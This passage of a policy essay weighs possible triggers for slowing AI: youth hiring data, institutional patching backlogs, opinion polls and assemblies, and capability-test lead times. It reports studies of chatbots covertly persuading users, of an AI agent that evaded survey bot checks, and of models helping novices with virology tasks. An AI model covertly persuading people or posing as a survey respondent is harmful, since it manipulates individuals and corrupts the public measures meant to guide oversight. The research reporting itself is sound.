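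The gap has widened from 15 per cent in July 2025. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no comparable gap among experienced workers and no sign of widespread job loss. Employment in the sample grew by about 6 per cent overall and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Firms were hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs, but those already in such jobs were no more likely than before to leave or lose them. Base pay followed much the same trend in more and less exposed jobs.

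In France, permanent hires of young people have also fallen more since late 2022 in occupations where AI can most easily perform or assist with the work, according to *Generative AI*, a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues that the Banque de France published on 8 October 2026. The study covers more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* put the decline at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But fewer contracts were ending too. Firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from other firms in total employment, so a trigger based on total employment would have missed the fall in hiring.

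In late October, by contrast, Statistics Canada reported "no broad evidence" that AI had substantially reduced hiring or increased the rate at which people leave or lose jobs, according to CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). Its researchers used labour force surveys from January 2006 to August 2026. Between the six months before November 2022 and the six months before August 2026, the hiring rate for people aged 15 to 29 fell from 4 to 3.3 per cent in jobs with little exposure to AI, but only from 3.2 to 3 per cent in jobs where AI is more likely to replace workers. If AI were the main reason young Canadians were struggling, hiring should have fallen more in the second group.

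The age range may explain some of the difference from the American result. People aged 15 to 29 include teenagers in summer jobs and workers with several years' experience, so a problem among new graduates might not show up in the Canadian figures. The evidence from Norway is harder to discount, because 35 per cent of workers there used generative AI in 2025, the highest share in Europe. *AI is not displacing young job seekers yet* (Norwegian SciTech News, 2026) reports that researchers in Norway used three methods and found no evidence that AI had made young workers particularly vulnerable.

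A Swedish study falls in between. It linked the overall fall in job advertisements mainly to a weaker economy, but found that young people were having more trouble finding work in AI-related fields while employment of older workers rose (Örebro University's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (2026)). SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found declines in the hiring of young workers in AI-exposed jobs in the United States and Britain. The decline is probably real in several countries, but it hasn't happened everywhere, and it doesn't simply follow how much people use AI.

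### Why it is hard to blame AI

The timing also fits rising interest rates. Iscenko and Millet (2026) found that US vacancies in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT's release in November, and then fell sharply. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates that March. A firm that stops recruiting shrinks gradually as people leave, so employment could start to fall in November even if the firm stopped recruiting in spring. *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI*, an essay in The Argument, makes the related objection that youth employment in exposed jobs began falling as soon as ChatGPT appeared, when companies had hardly worked out how to use it.

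Brynjolfsson and colleagues have a good answer for the later years, because the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked. Occupations sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, also tend to have little exposure to AI. When the researchers adjusted for this sensitivity, the difference in youth employment growth between the most and least AI-exposed fifths of occupations fell only from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points. But their measure of sensitivity predates 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss how the 2022 rate increases affected office work.

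Besides AI, another possible cause is earlier over-hiring. In Canada, the hiring rate in coding-intensive jobs was above 5 per cent around 2020 and 2021, then fell to 2.5 per cent in 2022 and 1.9 per cent in 2026. Tahsin Mehdi, a co-author of the Statistics Canada study, said firms may simply have been correcting for hiring too many people during the pandemic.

Over-hiring explains only part of the American gap, which remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms and computer occupations. They also estimated that youth employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. The end of the pandemic hiring boom would account for 13 points of that fall, leaving about 17 that it doesn't explain.

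Adjusting for education changes the estimate most. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and when the researchers accounted for this, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths halved from 18 points to 9. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the adjusted gap runs from slightly below zero to 20 points. It isn't clear which figure is better. The adjustment corrects an error if the pandemic damaged students' education, or if demand for graduates fell for some other reason. But if AI is replacing graduates because it is good at the kind of knowledge universities teach, the adjustment removes part of the effect the researchers are trying to measure.

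Remote work causes a similar problem. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) points out that many jobs people can do from home are also easy to automate, and some economists think remote work has made firms less willing to take on beginners. Adjusting for remote work reduces the American gap only to about 15 points, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that another team, using online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that remote work accounted for much more of the gap.

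All these comparisons depend on exposure scores, most of which measure what AI could do. The main score in the American study comes from GPT-4's ratings of how far a language model could automate the tasks in each occupation. Suppose two firms each employ ten young bookkeepers. One gives the bookkeepers' invoice work to AI, and the other doesn't use AI but loses its biggest client. If each firm cuts five bookkeepers, all ten lost jobs count towards the gap between exposed and less exposed work.

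Scores based on actual use are better. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's records of the tasks people give its Claude models, which distinguish between handing over a task and getting help with it. Youth employment fell in occupations where people mostly handed tasks over, but not in those where they mostly got help. This is the study's best evidence that AI caused some of the gap, but the records cover only one company's models and don't show why employers cut jobs.

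Data on individual firms could help, but ADP removes firms' names, so the researchers can't tell which ones adopted AI. The French study has data on firms' use of AI, and its finding on total employment is evidence against large job losses so far. But growing firms may be more likely to buy AI, and their growth could hide the jobs that AI replaced. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they have not estimated AI's causal effect.

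### Why a general unemployment trigger would miss the change

The best-known trigger based on labour-market data is the Sahm rule, which the economist Claudia Sahm proposed in 2019 to start payments to households early in a recession. The rule is met when the three-month average of the unemployment rate is at least 0.5 percentage points above its lowest level of the past year. Anyone can calculate this from the published unemployment rate, which statisticians revise very little, and no official has to judge whether the economy is bad enough to justify payments.

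Suppose 2 million young workers hold exposed jobs in a labour force of 170 million. If employment in those jobs fell by 19 per cent and everyone affected became unemployed, 380,000 more people would be out of work. This would raise the unemployment rate by about 0.22 percentage points, less than half the increase needed to trigger the rule.

Even 0.22 points is too high, because youth employment in exposed jobs fell by 11 per cent, which is 220,000 people in this example, or 0.13 points. Some of them would find other work or go back to college, so they wouldn't count as unemployed. The fall also took more than three and a half years, while the Sahm rule covers only one. For these workers alone to trigger the rule, about 850,000 of the 2 million would have to become unemployed within roughly a year.

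A much smaller threshold would detect the change, but ordinary fluctuations would also trigger it. Canada's unemployment rate fell by 0.3 percentage points in November 2026, to 6.4 per cent (Statistics Canada's *Labour Force Survey, November 2026* (2026)), which is more than the whole effect in the example. At the other extreme, Anthropic proposes managing the pace of displacement when unemployment is about 10 per cent. Reaching that level would take nearly 10 million more unemployed Americans than there were when it published the plan, or 25 times the number in the example.

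The Sahm rule can also give false alarms. In July 2024 the US unemployment rate reached 4.3 per cent, and the three-month average was 0.53 points above its low, but no recession followed. Unemployment had risen partly because more people, including immigrants, had started looking for work. If the rule had been used to trigger an AI slowdown, it would have done so for a reason that had little to do with AI. It would also trigger one in an ordinary recession.

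### What a narrower trigger gains and loses

A trigger could use data only on young people in exposed jobs. In the example, the missing 380,000 workers are 19 per cent of that group but only 0.22 per cent of the labour force, so this trigger could detect the drop years before one based on the whole labour force.

The hypothetical labour-market trigger introduced at the start would begin a slowdown if the gap between exposed and other young workers widened by 5 percentage points within a year. In the ADP data, the gap widened from 15 to 19 per cent between July 2025 and June 2026. That 4-point increase falls just short of the threshold, but it would have started a slowdown if the threshold had been 3 points.

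However, the 5-point trigger would probably have fired before ChatGPT existed. Between mid-2020 and November 2022, as the pandemic boom in office work faded, youth employment in the most exposed occupations fell by about 13 points relative to the least exposed, or more than 5 points a year. The trigger uses a slightly different measure, but it too could fire because of changes unrelated to AI.

The reading also depends on who supplies the data. The American Community Survey, a large government survey, shows a much smaller gap than ADP:

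| Gap between the most and least exposed young workers, 2022–24 | ADP payrolls | American Community Survey |
|---|---|---|
| All sectors | 13.2 points | 2.2 points |
| Professional, information and financial services | 23.1 points | 21.3 points |
| Education, health and public administration | 7.4 points | None (employment grew 24.5 points more in the most exposed jobs) |

A trigger set at 10 points would have been met in ADP's payroll data but not in the survey. The two sources show very similar declines at professional and financial firms, so the decline there is unlikely to result from which firms use ADP. They differ mainly on schools, hospitals and government. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey explain some of this difference, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues still warn against assuming that the gap is as large across the whole economy as it is in ADP's data.

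Researchers can unintentionally change the result by changing their method. Earlier versions of the American study led with a calculation that compared workers within the same firms and gave a gap of 13 per cent in July 2025. The simpler calculation used now gives 15 per cent for the same month. The two-point difference is almost half of what the invented trigger requires. The within-firm estimates have also become more sensitive to how the researchers process the data.

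Official surveys often include too few people from narrow groups to settle such disagreements. Suppose a monthly survey reaches 100,000 adults in a country with 270 million adults. It would include only about 740 of the 2 million young workers in exposed jobs. Chance alone could move the estimate of their number by about 7 per cent in either direction, more than the change the trigger is meant to detect. A government could combine several months of answers to reduce this error, but the result would come later.

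Using many narrow triggers also makes a false alarm more likely. If a government watches 20 groups of workers and each trigger has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm in a given year, the chance of at least one that year is 64 per cent. If it watches only one group, it may choose the wrong one. According to the essay in The Argument, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton suggested a decade ago that nobody should train as a radiologist any more, but radiology jobs are now more popular than ever. The essay also warns against helping early-career workers and then discovering that mid-career workers were the ones in trouble. Another study that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates in California, which an indicator of youth hiring could miss.

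On this evidence, a narrow indicator justifies a closer look at particular occupations, but it depends too much on the choice of data and method to trigger a slowdown automatically.

### Who could distort the figures?

The number of layoffs that employers attribute to AI is the easiest figure to distort. The French Treasury, DG Trésor, has noted that firms sometimes blame AI for redundancies they make for other reasons. A chief executive may prefer to tell investors that AI has made the company more efficient rather than admit that sales are weak or that it hired too many people. When Jack Dorsey said AI tools would let Block cut more than 4,000 jobs, outsiders could not easily check how many of those jobs AI could replace.

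If layoffs blamed on AI could trigger restrictions on its use, the incentive to blame AI would reverse, and firms would blame the economy instead. A count of jobs avoids both problems because nobody has to give a reason, but it doesn't show why the number changed.

Employers can affect job counts by changing job titles. ADP assigns workers to occupations largely from their titles, and about 30 per cent of the records in the American sample have none, so the researchers fill in what they can from the same worker's other records. Suppose a firm renames its young bookkeepers "client advisers". If the new title belongs to a less exposed occupation, bookkeeping jobs will seem to have disappeared and the gap will widen, even though nobody has left. The new title may be accurate, since the job may have changed once AI took over the routine work. An employer that wanted to narrow the gap would give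 other young staff titles from exposed occupations.

A single firm has little influence on a national figure. One that employs 1,000 of the 2 million young workers in exposed jobs accounts for 0.05 per cent of them. Gaming would be a much bigger problem if the rule measured each firm separately and restricted those that cut too many jobs. Firms couldn't hide cuts from the ADP measure by moving young workers to part-time hours instead of dismissing them, because it counts only full-time workers.

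Governments can influence labour-market data more than firms can. On 1 August 2025 President Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, hours after the agency reported weak job growth and lowered its figures for May and June by a combined 258,000 jobs. Trump claimed without evidence that the numbers were rigged. Revisions like these are normal, because some employers answer late. But if such a figure could halt a profitable industry, officials would have even more reason to pressure the people who calculate it. They could cut a survey's budget, delay a release or choose a more convenient definition without falsifying any data.

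Data can also be missing. The US government shutdown in the autumn of 2025 prevented the agency from collecting its household survey for October, so there is no official unemployment rate for that month. A rule based on a three-month average needs to specify what happens when a month is missing.

The most useful safeguard is to decide how to do the calculation before anyone knows the result. A law could specify the age group, the list of occupations exposed to AI and the formula, and require the agency to publish the old and new versions of the measure side by side whenever it changes its method. The list would need updating as AI improves, but on a set schedule, so that nobody could add or remove an occupation to get a particular result.

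A second safeguard is to require two sources to agree. A government could combine private payroll records with the employment records that firms already file for unemployment insurance. If each source has a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm and their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 1 per cent. But the rule would also miss more real problems. If each source independently detects 80 per cent of them, both will detect 64 per cent. Agreement also doesn't help when both sources correctly measure a fall in employment that AI didn't cause, such as one due to interest rates. To address this, the rule could also compare young workers with experienced workers in the same occupations, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues do, although it would then miss cases where AI replaces both.

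The government would also need a legal right to the data, because a company could stop sharing its records if its customers disliked the consequences. Outside researchers can't inspect ADP's private records, although the Stanford team publishes updated results every month. Official records would be more dependable if independent researchers could use them securely and recalculate the result.

Finally, the law could protect the people who produce the figures. McEntarfer's four-year term did not prevent her dismissal after about a year and a half. A rule allowing removal only for proven misconduct would protect them better, if the courts upheld it. So would a fixed publication date and a requirement that the agency release the figure to everyone at the same time, before any minister or president could ask for a different one.

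## Can the readiness of institutions and the public be measured?

Outsiders can measure an institution's readiness by timing how fast it does a job, not by counting its preparations. Public readiness is harder to measure, because the share of people who say they want AI slowed depends heavily on the other answers a poll offers.

Writing on OpenAI's behalf in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) warned that AI capabilities could outpace the institutions responsible for governing them. Lehane wanted shared standards for when development should slow or stop, but proposed no way to tell when the institutions had fallen behind.

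### Preparations and performance

The easiest things to count are preparations, such as a regulator's staff, the laws a parliament has passed and a ministry's emergency plans. But these can disappear quickly or turn out not to work.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests how useful AI models are for cyberattacks and bioweapons, and has agreements with several large developers. It would score well on a checklist of institutional readiness. But it exists only by executive action, as pollsters explained to voters in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), so a future administration could close it.

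Pandemic planning provides a better-known warning about measuring readiness. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries largely on their laws, plans and laboratories, ranked the United States first and Britain second. Both then had more covid deaths per head than many countries ranked far below them. Researchers who later adjusted for older populations and uncounted deaths judged the index more favourably, but a government that trusted its ranking in early 2020 would still have been badly misled.

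Measures of performance record how well an institution does its actual work, such as fixing software flaws. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) summarises data from the telecoms company Verizon on about 13,000 organisations. The median time from detecting a flaw to fully patching it rose from 32 days to 43 in a year. The organisations had fully fixed only 26 per cent of the flaws that the US government lists as known to be used by attackers, down from 38 per cent.

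Patching also has a standard for what is good enough, which Gandhi and colleagues could not find for resilience in general. Defenders have to patch a flaw before attackers can exploit it. If criminals need ten days to turn a newly published flaw into a working attack, an organisation that takes 43 days to patch it is exposed for 33 of them. If AI cuts the attackers' time to two days, the exposure grows to 41 days, even though the organisation patches as fast as before.

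Verizon's figures worsened before the surge in AI-assisted bug-hunting, so AI probably didn't cause the change. That would be a serious objection with employment data, but it matters less here because a hospital with an unpatched flaw is vulnerable whatever caused the delay. The hospital would benefit from more time before stronger hacking models reach the public, though it might benefit even more from hiring two engineers.

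More recent figures show how much AI can add to the workload. In April 2026 Anthropic and about 50 partners began using its Mythos model to search important software for flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 22 May, and the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to verifying, disclosing and patching them. The Next Web's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in one month* described these flaws as candidates and reported that 1,726 had been validated and 97 patched.

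That is under 6 per cent of the validated flaws, but a month isn't long to write and test a fix. A trigger would need to be based on a longer record of the backlog, and someone other than Anthropic would need to do the counting. Five months into the project, the security firm VulnCheck found many discrepancies in the published data, which covered only a small fraction of the findings.

Disease surveillance also has a standard, the 7-1-7 target, under which a country should detect an outbreak within seven days, notify the authorities within one more and complete its first response within another seven. But dangerous outbreaks are rare, so one slow detection can change a country's average a lot. If a country detects four outbreaks in five days each and a fifth in 30, its average doubles from five days to ten. Unannounced drills would provide more measurements.

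Queues for drug approval are a poor trigger for a different reason. Most of the time a drug takes to reach approval goes on trials rather than the regulator's review. Amodei of Anthropic fears that AI will overload the system, and writes that a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory pipeline in the United States or Europe. The US Food and Drug Administration aims to finish its standard review within ten months of accepting an application, or six for a priority drug.

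Suppose AI doubles the number of good drugs submitted for approval, and the drug agency's reviews take 15 months instead of ten. The agency isn't keeping up, but patients still get more new treatments than before. The obvious remedy is to hire more reviewers, since slowing AI would shorten the queue by reducing the number of good drugs in it.

Court backlogs are a similarly unreliable measure because they also grow after strikes, budget cuts and pandemics. If AI-written claims do overload a court, it can charge for filing them or limit automated filing without anyone slowing the training of models.

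Of these four, patching time is the best candidate for a trigger. It is measured often, slow patching is dangerous, and a slowdown could reduce the danger. The slowdown should apply to public release, because a halt in training would also delay defenders' tools. Defenders should get the new model early, as they did with Mythos.

### Who gains from being unready

If a rule slows AI until an institution is ready, people who want AI slowed have a reason to keep the institution unready. Under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, for instance, the pause would last until a new regulator was running and had set its rules. A senator who wanted the pause to continue could vote against the regulator's budget, while one who wanted it to end could fund an office of ten people and declare the regulator open.

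An agency's performance is harder to fake than its preparation, but it is easy to worsen deliberately. If an agency receives 35 models a month to review and can handle 40, its backlog shrinks by five a month. If a director who dislikes AI then moves a quarter of the reviewers to other work, the agency can handle only 30, and the backlog grows by five a month. The director hasn't falsified anything and may have a respectable reason for the move. Outsiders could get the same result by sending the agency hundreds of AI-written complaints to investigate.

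Patching is less exposed to this kind of sabotage, because a hospital that leaves flaws open on purpose may be hacked, and no single hospital can move a national median much. Companies are more likely to be tempted to make their patching look better than it is. Organisations had fully fixed only about a quarter of the flaws on the government's list, so the median repair time of 43 days presumably leaves out many unfixed flaws. A company could improve its median by giving up on difficult repairs. A trigger should therefore track the number of open flaws as well as repair times, and outside testers should do some of the scanning.

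The law could make delay unpleasant for the regulators responsible for it. If the backlog passed a set level, the law might automatically give the agency more money and an outside manager to spend it. An expiry date on the slowdown would also reduce the gain from stalling, but then people who want AI to move fast could stall instead, since they would only have to wait for it to expire.

### What Americans tell pollsters

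The October 2025 statement on superintelligence calls for a ban that would last until there was strong public buy-in, which someone would have to measure. Surveys are the obvious place to start, and many now include questions about AI.

For *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), Pew Research Center asked 3,488 US adults between 22 and 28 June whether AI would lead to more or fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years. Seventy-one per cent expected fewer jobs, 5 per cent expected more, 10 per cent thought AI would not make much difference and 14 per cent were not sure. The margin of error was 1.8 points. In *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, McClain and Park (2026) report that 64 per cent expected fewer jobs in August 2024. The rise since then was steepest among adults under 30, from 61 to 73 per cent.

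People who expect fewer jobs are making a forecast, not requesting a policy. They may want AI slowed, or they may want retraining, a shorter working week or no action at all.

Pew has asked its question about feelings for longer, so we can see how a trigger based on it would have behaved. The share of adults more concerned than excited about AI in daily life jumped from 38 per cent in December 2022 to 52 per cent in the summer of 2023. It then hardly moved, at 51 per cent in 2024, 50 in 2025 and 52 in 2026, although AI improved enormously over those three years. A trigger set at "more than half" would have fired in 2023, switched off in 2025 and fired again in 2026. The last two changes would have come from movements of one or two points, which chance alone could produce.

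Poll questions about the pace of AI come closer to what a trigger needs. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* reports that in February 2026, 63 per cent of Americans thought the pace was too fast, 19 per cent thought it was about right, 2 per cent thought it was too slow and 16 per cent were not sure. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a January Fox News poll of voters in which 59 per cent said the pace was too fast, 33 per cent said it was right and 6 per cent said it was too slow. Almost nobody in the Fox News poll was undecided, which may be why a much larger share called the pace right than in Pew's survey.

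Other pollsters found somewhat larger majorities. In an Economist/YouGov poll, 71 per cent thought AI was developing too fast, according to TechRadar's *Most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast*. In a March Ipsos poll, 66 per cent agreed that AI development needed to slow down, according to the campaign group Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026).

In each of these polls, a majority of Americans think AI is moving too fast. But "too fast" could refer to training, release or adoption, and someone who dislikes their bank's chatbot may have no opinion on training runs. It is also unclear whom the public would trust to act. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that in the February survey of 5,119 adults, 67 per cent distrusted the government to regulate AI and 59 per cent distrusted companies. Yet 65 per cent told the Annenberg Public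 Policy Center at about the same time that the government had done too little to regulate AI.

### How the alternative changes the answer

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) shows the effect of wording most clearly. It surveyed 1,007 likely voters online on 10 and 11 June, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. The survey twice offered voters a ban on building AI more powerful than today's "for the time being", until research proved it safe, each time against different alternatives. It did the same with a ban on new data centres in the voter's community.

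| Ban | Alternative | Chose the ban | Chose the alternative | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More powerful AI | No regulation of AI developers | 63% | 17% | 19% |
| More powerful AI | Mandatory safety measures | 21% | 66% | 13% |
| Local data centres | Data centres with no AI rules | 57% | 21% | 22% |
| Local data centres | Data centres with AI safety rules | 38% | 47% | 15% |

Voters' support for a ban on more powerful AI fell by 42 points when the alternative was safety rules instead of no regulation. These answers are consistent, because most voters like safety rules best, a ban second and no regulation least. But if majority support for a ban triggered a slowdown, whether it happened would depend on who chose the alternative in the poll question.

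Adding arguments to a survey question sometimes changes the answers only slightly. In April 2023 YouGov tested three versions of a question about a six-month pause on some AI development. Support was 58 per cent with no arguments, 61 per cent with an argument in favour and 60 per cent with arguments on both sides.

Mentioning China changes answers more. In an older poll by America's New Majority Project, the share who wanted policies to develop AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points, but only to 33 per cent, after people considered China becoming the world leader. Swartz, in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that in April 2026 a majority of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Voters also want America to stay ahead, so pollsters who ask about only one of these wishes will miss the conflict.

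People also differ in what they picture when they hear "AI". For *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, Second Raven asked 500 US adults in October 2025 whether they agreed that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, then had an AI interviewer ask what they were thinking of. Among those who thought only about effects on individuals, 62 per cent agreed and 10 per cent disagreed, compared with 31 per cent and 39 per cent among those who also considered society. A week of news about layoffs could move people from the first group to the second and change the survey result, even if nobody's experience of AI had changed.

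### Polls, votes and assemblies

A government could wait for an election to get firmer evidence of consent than a poll provides, because people's votes have consequences. But voters choose a candidate for many reasons, and someone who wants AI slowed may still vote for the candidate who most supports it because they agree with that candidate on taxes or abortion. Elections also follow a fixed calendar unrelated to AI.

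A referendum separates the question from other issues and can bind the government, but it is slow, and the United States has no procedure for holding one nationally. Swiss citizens who want to change their constitution have 18 months to collect 100,000 signatures, and the vote may come years later. The result would also still depend on the wording. On the AI Policy Institute's figures, a ban would win easily against no regulation and lose badly against safety rules. Referendums seem better suited to ending a slowdown than to starting one, because a slowdown gives people time to debate the question.

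Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls are meant to show what people would think if they had time to learn about a subject. Organisers choose participants at random, give them balanced briefings and let them question experts and talk in small groups. In a deliberative poll, participants also answer the same questions before and after this process.

Both methods have been tried on questions about AI. In early 2024, 60 randomly selected people in Belgium spent three weekends discussing the future of AI in the European Union. In October 2023, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and Meta ran a deliberative poll of 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Most participants in the poll accepted chatbots that behave like humans, as long as users know they are talking to a machine.

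That answer is more useful than "concerned" or "excited" because it includes a condition that a company could meet. An assembly on slowing AI might accept faster release if hospitals could patch their systems within a week. But whoever pays for an assembly usually has a say in its agenda. Meta's forum was about how chatbots should behave, a subject of obvious interest to Meta, and not about whether to slow AI down.

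The size of an assembly limits what its votes can prove. With 60 people, chance can move a result by about 13 points in either direction, so a vote of 55 to 45 per cent doesn't show what a majority of the country would decide. With 1,545 people the figure is about 2.5 points, if the calculation ignores their division into four countries. The wider public, which has not attended the briefings, may also reject the conclusion of people who have.

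For a trigger, an assembly could decide which question to ask and which alternatives to offer, because a poll can't show whether its question is sensible. A large poll could then ask that question every few months to detect changes in opinion, which a single assembly can't do.

### Buying or persuading a majority

Money can influence all of these methods. In August 2025, technology investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group, Public First Action. Political spending would be much larger if an election or referendum could stop a company from training its next model.

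Polls are easier to influence, since a group can commission its own. The industry association TechNet reported in its *National Tracking Poll* (2025) that 69 per cent of voters were concerned about other countries moving faster on AI. On the other side, a survey by Blue Rose Research set policies for workers against incentives for technology companies that might profit "while eliminating jobs". The think tank ITIF attacked that survey in *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), and it had a point, because few people choose the second option when a pollster describes it like that.

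The companies that a slowdown would restrain also have a newer means of influence in the AI models they control. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

AI can also be more persuasive than skilled humans. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation. Elite competitive debaters, who had picked the issues and prepared for about eight hours, moved the rating by 8.3 points. AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. In the fourth experiment, AI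 raised donations to Save the Children by 21p out of a £1 bonus, compared with 7p for the canvassers.

AI's advantage came largely from how much it wrote. It wrote 294 words per message, compared with the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Persuasion rose with the number of factual claims, whether or not they were accurate, and listeners were poor at spotting the false ones.

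People were paid to have all these conversations. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested something closer to ordinary use by giving 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, some people's chatbot quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, too little to distinguish from zero, while one openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points. A more sensitive three-question scale did detect a small effect from the quiet persuasion.

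Covert persuasion had so little effect partly because 40 per cent of its targets never encountered the argument, even after the researchers added economic news and conversation topics to create more openings. The rest usually got only a passing mention. People also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it. A determined company might have more success, since Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions and did not train it to persuade. They would expect even less effect on a more polarised subject.

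If the 21-point effect carried over to a question about slowing AI, one adult in seven, or nearly 39 million Americans, would need to have such a conversation to move national opinion by 3 points. That would be hard to arrange and even harder to hide, so an assembly is a much easier target. If all 60 members of a panel like Belgium's had the same conversation while reading up on the subject, about 13 might change sides, though hearing the opposing case at the assembly would presumably win some of them back. To guard against this, organisers could keep members' names private and record the answers they get from chatbots.

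Another weakness of online polls is that AI can answer them. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent that passed 99.8 per cent of the checks meant to catch bots and careless respondents. In a poll of 1,000 people split evenly, adding 50 fake respondents to one side would give it 52 per cent. Polls that anyone can volunteer for, like many cheap online surveys, are the most vulnerable. Pew recruits its panel by posting invitations to randomly chosen addresses, which makes it much harder for a bot to join.

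AI's persuasive effect also fades. It had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later. A campaign to set off or block a trigger would therefore work best just before a poll. A poll used as a trigger should come on a date that nobody outside the polling body knows, with the wording settled long before, whereas employment figures are safer with a fixed publication date. Requiring the same result in two polls six months apart would protect further against such campaigns, but it would delay the trigger by six months.

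## Which kind of trigger gives warning in time?

Capability tests can warn of a harm before it happens, while labour-market data usually show a harm only after it has begun. But confirming a test result can take up most of that lead time.

Lead time is the time from when a slowdown takes effect to when the harm would occur. If an attack would come on 1 December and the slowdown takes effect on 1 October, the lead time is two months. If the slowdown doesn't take effect until the following 1 January, the lead time is minus one month, and the slowdown can't prevent the attack.

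Before a slowdown takes effect, a signal has to appear, researchers have to confirm it, someone with authority has to decide to slow down, and the decision has to change what companies do. The table gives estimates of how long each step takes for a biological-weapons capability and for the loss of office jobs.

| Step | Biological-weapons ability | Loss of office jobs |
|---|---|---|
| The clock starts | Training ends | Employers start using AI instead of recruiting |
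| Signal appears | 0.25 months, for a week of outside testing | 4 months, for three months of hiring figures and a five-week wait for the last of them |
| Signal is confirmed | 8 months, from the start of a laboratory trial to its publication | 12 months (assumption) |
| Decision is taken | 1 month (assumption) | 6 months (assumption) |
| Action bites | At once, if developers only have to withhold models (assumption) | 18 months, the delay before most of the draft SAFE AI Act's measures would start |
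| Total | 9.25 months | 40 months |

The first two durations for biology come from real tests. SecureBio, which tests what AI models know about biology, had access to unreleased versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the laboratory trial, in which 153 novices had eight weeks to attempt tasks that model how to make a virus. About half could use leading AI models as well as the internet. The trial began on 26 June 2025, and the results came out on 18 February 2026.

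The lead time also depends on when the harm would occur. Suppose the developer releases the model a month after training ends, with filters that stop it from helping attackers. Four months later, another developer publishes an equally capable open-weight model, which anyone can run without filters. An attacker then needs the six months Karnofsky allows, so the attack comes 11 months after training ends. A slowdown that waits for the trial would take effect at 9.25 months, 1.75 months before the attack, while one that follows directly from the first test would take effect at 1.25 months, 9.75 months before the attack.

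The 1.75 months of lead time could easily disappear. The trial's eight months don't include planning. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in early 2025, but the trial that tested whether such knowledge helps novices didn't start until late June. Adding two months for planning would make the lead time negative. The lead time would also be negative if an open-weight model caught up in two months instead of four, as one did in November 2026.

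Even a positive lead time may be useless. In the example, the open-weight model is public by month 5, and nobody can recall it in month 9. The deadline for a slowdown is therefore that model's release, six months before the attack. A slowdown based on the first test would start nearly four months before the release, but would help only if it also bound the open-weight developer. A slowdown that waits for the trial would start more than four months after the release.

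Job losses happen gradually, and the harm starts with the first graduate who doesn't get an offer. The slowdown starts 40 months after that, a lead time of minus 40 months. If employers cut the jobs at an even rate over five years, two-thirds are gone by then, and a slowdown can still protect the rest. If they cut them over two years, the last job is gone 16 months before the slowdown starts.

Most of that delay is political. If Congress had passed the rule in advance, the decision might take one month and employers might have three more to comply. The slowdown would then start in month 20, early enough to protect two-thirds of the jobs in the five-year case and a sixth in the two-year case.

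### When tests come late and hiring data come early

A capability test can give warning before the harm occurs, because somebody still has to release the model, and an attacker has to get hold of it and use it successfully. Employment figures count jobs already lost, so they give warning only after the harm has begun.

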